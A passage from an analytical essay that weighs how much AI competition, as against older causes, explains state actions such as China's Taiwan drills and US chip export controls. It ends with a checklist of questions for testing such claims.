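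Other writers have been more careful about what they credit to AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote that Taiwan's disputed status already raises fears of conflict and that an AI race would "exacerbate existing tensions". The claim that AI would add to an existing danger is easier to defend than the claim that AI is its main cause. A Lawfare article on Taiwan and chips still gave Taiwanese opposition to unification, Chinese military modernisation and political dysfunction in Washington as reasons for growing danger. In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Katzke and Futerman separated two American aims that writers often merge: staying ahead of China in technology generally and racing to build superintelligence. They judged that the second aim had "not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy".

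### How the mistake happens

Shapiro began studying AI at a Florida university a few months before writing the column, and this convinced Shapiro that AI may decide the balance of power. People who have just learned a lot about one cause will see it in many places. People who work on AI have this bias for longer, because they read about the AI side of every event. Specialists on Taiwanese politics have the opposite bias, so it helps to ask what a specialist in the rival cause would say.

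Using chips as a proxy for AI makes it easier to credit AI with too much. Shapiro listed smartphones, cloud computing and warfare among the uses of TSMC's chips, then drew a conclusion mostly about AI.

Writers can also pick the events that fit. A writer who mentions only the Chinese drill of December 2024, which came soon after new American chip controls, could make a link between AI and the drills look convincing. Even if three of China's eight large drills had followed AI events, that would be weak evidence of AI's influence. If AI companies announce something notable every four weeks on average, at random times, there is a 39% chance of an announcement in the two weeks before any given drill. About three of the eight drills would then follow an announcement that closely by chance, and the probability that none would is under 2%.

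The order of events is just as misleading. The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked it six months later, on 20 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which alarmed Washington, on the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, later said that R1 showed Trump had been right. A reader who didn't know about the platform could easily think that Chinese competition had prompted the decision.

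Official labels mislead readers who apply them to everything in a document. Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the American "Winning the Race" plan of July 2025 called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. The administration was removing such references across the government, including in offices that had nothing to do with AI. The race was only a label for that item, though it may have been a real motive for others, such as faster permits for data centres.

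Some writers treat rivalry with China and competition over AI as a single cause, so nobody could test them separately. In June 2025, Axios' political column *Behind the Curtain* described China and AI supremacy as "fully merging into one existential threat". On that view, any hostile act towards China, even a tariff on furniture, is AI policy by definition.

### Who gains from the AI explanation

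Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

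Companies later used the argument against particular laws. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, from building data centres to relaxing copyright, so the argument can't explain why OpenAI made any particular proposal.

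There was also money for people who made the case. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War", and went on to co-write *Superintelligence Strategy*. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, which according to Transformer manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies do business in China, complained that AI laboratories and their investors were the loudest supporters of the idea that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting advantage.

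These interests explain why the story spread, but they don't make it false. Wang and Aschenbrenner may have invested in what they already believed. Companies also disagree about how to win the race. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The race story alone can't explain a policy if companies use it to defend both that policy and its opposite.

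Officials and writers have smaller incentives of their own. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. A columnist would struggle to sell an article saying that Beijing wants Taiwan for the same reasons as in 1949.

### A race against regulation

Several legal scholars think officials and companies invoke the AI race mainly to avoid regulation. Arbel and Tokson collected examples from Vice President Vance, senators and lobbyists, who cited the race to argue against pausing AI development or letting states write their own AI laws. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) called this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules and getting ahead, and found it among officials and firms in the United States and China.

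Abiri also pointed out that the pattern is older than AI, because internet companies had long claimed that rules would hurt them against competitors. Corporate lobbying against rules is therefore an older cause of deregulation, and some American deregulation would probably have happened without fear of Chinese AI.

The argument that the US must stay ahead of China on AI doesn't always win support for a policy, even from senators who accept it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The industry's advertisements warned that China must not get "the upper hand". On 1 July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Chuck Schumer voted to remove it, although he had said that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Ted Cruz, who had championed the measure, also voted to remove it.

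All these scholars have a policy to promote. Abiri, who teaches at a law school in China, wants stronger safety rules. Arbel and Tokson want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules, as it does with other technologies. The scholars' evidence that people use the AI race as an argument consists of public quotations, which anyone can check. It is harder to establish whether those people would have wanted the same policies anyway, and the scholars' own interest in the answer matters more there.

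### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, disputes the idea that China is racing to build AGI. In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders wanted factories, hospitals and offices to adopt AI, because China needs new sources of growth. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

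Transformer also noted that China's "AI+" plan, its main policy for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led project would probably require. The second point is better evidence, because a government can hide a document more easily than several hundred thousand chips and the power stations to run them. Graylin added that Beijing makes Chinese companies seek approval before buying Nvidia's processors, which slows China's AI laboratories. This could mean that Beijing is in no hurry to reach AGI, or that it accepts a delay now so that Chinese chipmakers can win later.

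Much of this evidence overlaps. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article with Transformer's editor, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work to support the same conclusion, so the three sources amount to little more than one assessment. Ó hÉigeartaigh also favours cooperation with China on AI safety, which would be much harder to argue for if China were racing. Graylin wants narrower export controls, but conceded that officials may have seen intelligence that the public has not.

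China's policy also moved a little in March 2026, when its new Five-Year Plan promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had written in 2025 that AGI was not a national priority, and the phrase is at least a step towards making it one. Transformer considered the wording too cautious to show commitment to any particular approach, and noted that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. A government in a hurry would more likely have announced a budget or a date, though it might keep both secret. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, openly say that they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Rendall and colleagues wrote only that China was not obviously racing, "at any rate in public".

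Most likely, Beijing competes hard over the use of AI but had not, by late 2026, organised the state around reaching AGI first. This lowers the prior odds that a Chinese drill or mineral ban is about AGI, but competition over who uses AI best could still be a motive.

Evidence that China is not racing to AGI tells us much less about American acts than about Chinese ones, because a government can act on a false belief as readily as on a true one. If the White House restricted chips because it believed China was racing, AI competition caused the restriction even if no one in Beijing was racing. Critics who show that the race is a fiction have therefore not shown that belief in it had no effect on policy, and much of their own alarm assumes that it did. Rendall and colleagues did test the American side, and took the decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that Washington had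 not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

### When AI gets too little credit

Officials may also hide an AI motive behind an older one. In January 2025, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen described their private conversations with President Biden's senior advisers in another Axios *Behind the Curtain* column. According to the column, every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI, whatever the advisers said in public, and "nothing else matters, they basically said". The reporters gave this as the reason for the limits on chips and chipmaking tools. If they were right, anyone who relied on the official text of the October 2022 controls, with its passages on missiles and nuclear weapons, would have given AI too little credit.

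The report is better evidence about motives in 2025 than in 2022. The advisers were about to leave office, and ChatGPT had changed how nearly everyone in Washington talked about AI. Suppose the chance that they would talk this way was 90% if AI had been the main motive all along, and 60% if it had become the main motive only after 2022. The report then raises the odds that AI was the main motive all along by a factor of only 1.5. It is much stronger evidence about the motive for the worldwide licensing rule that BIS published the same week. The motive was hardly secret by then, since the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reported that Sullivan had named AI at a White House briefing when a reporter asked about the greatest threat to the country.

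In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said he called for "as large of a lead as possible" in September 2022 because officials were already convinced that AI would transform nearly everything and that computing power was central to it. His 2022 exercise on an AI arms race fits this account. It covered outcomes ranging from trade wars to the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

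Like any memoir, the interview makes its subject look far-sighted. But Sullivan also credited the first Trump administration with pioneering this kind of restriction when it kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. That evidence for an older cause is easier to believe, because he had little to gain from praising a rival administration. Together, his two statements support the conclusion that AI enlarged a policy already under way before the 2022 controls.

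Governments can also use older causes as convenient labels. BIS, for instance, had a legal reason to write about weapons in 2022, regardless of its main concern. A government might call a ban on AI chips a human-rights measure because its allies would find that easier to support. As with an AI label, we can test the stated reason by asking whether the act would change if that reason did.

AI can also influence policy too slowly for anyone to notice a trigger. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traced the work on the 2022 controls to people who had moved between CSET and the White House science office, including Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny. An analyst who looked for an AI event in the weeks before October 2022 would miss three years of research, hiring and persuasion. This part of the account deserves some extra trust because the article discloses that Transformer's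 main funder also funded CSET.

Counts are no better at detecting slow effects. Suppose AI raised a state's export restrictions from 2 a year to 2.2. Over ten years the state would impose about 22 instead of 20, but a state whose rate had not changed would reach 22 or more about 36% of the time. It would take roughly two centuries of counting to tell the two rates apart with any confidence. A count that shows no rise is therefore good evidence against a large effect of AI, but provides almost no evidence against a small one.

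### The same tests for both mistakes

The October 2022 chip controls included limits on tools for making flash memory, which is evidence against treating them purely as an AI policy. The way BIS scored processors is also a reason not to take its emphasis on weapons at face value.

Dates can also be evidence for or against AI as the cause. A draft that predates the supposed AI trigger is evidence against it, as the Republican platform is in the DeepSeek example. But Buchanan's 2020 article on computing power is evidence against the view that officials invented the AI motive after ChatGPT.

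Even critics of the race story can get dates wrong. Transformer listed model weights among the exports that the United States restricted in October 2022, but BIS did not control them until January 2025. This error makes the 2022 rule look more like an AI policy than it was.

These questions help with any claim that AI drove a state to act, or that it didn't:

- Does the writer mean that AI decided whether the state acted, when and on what scale, or only how?
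- Which older cause could explain the same act, and would the evidence look any different if that cause were the real one?
- Did officials start work before the AI event that supposedly moved them?
- Do the details of the act suit AI better than they suit the official reason?
- Did governments with little stake in AI do the same thing?
- How many similar acts did the writer leave out?
- Who gains if people believe the explanation, and do its supporters all rely on the same source?
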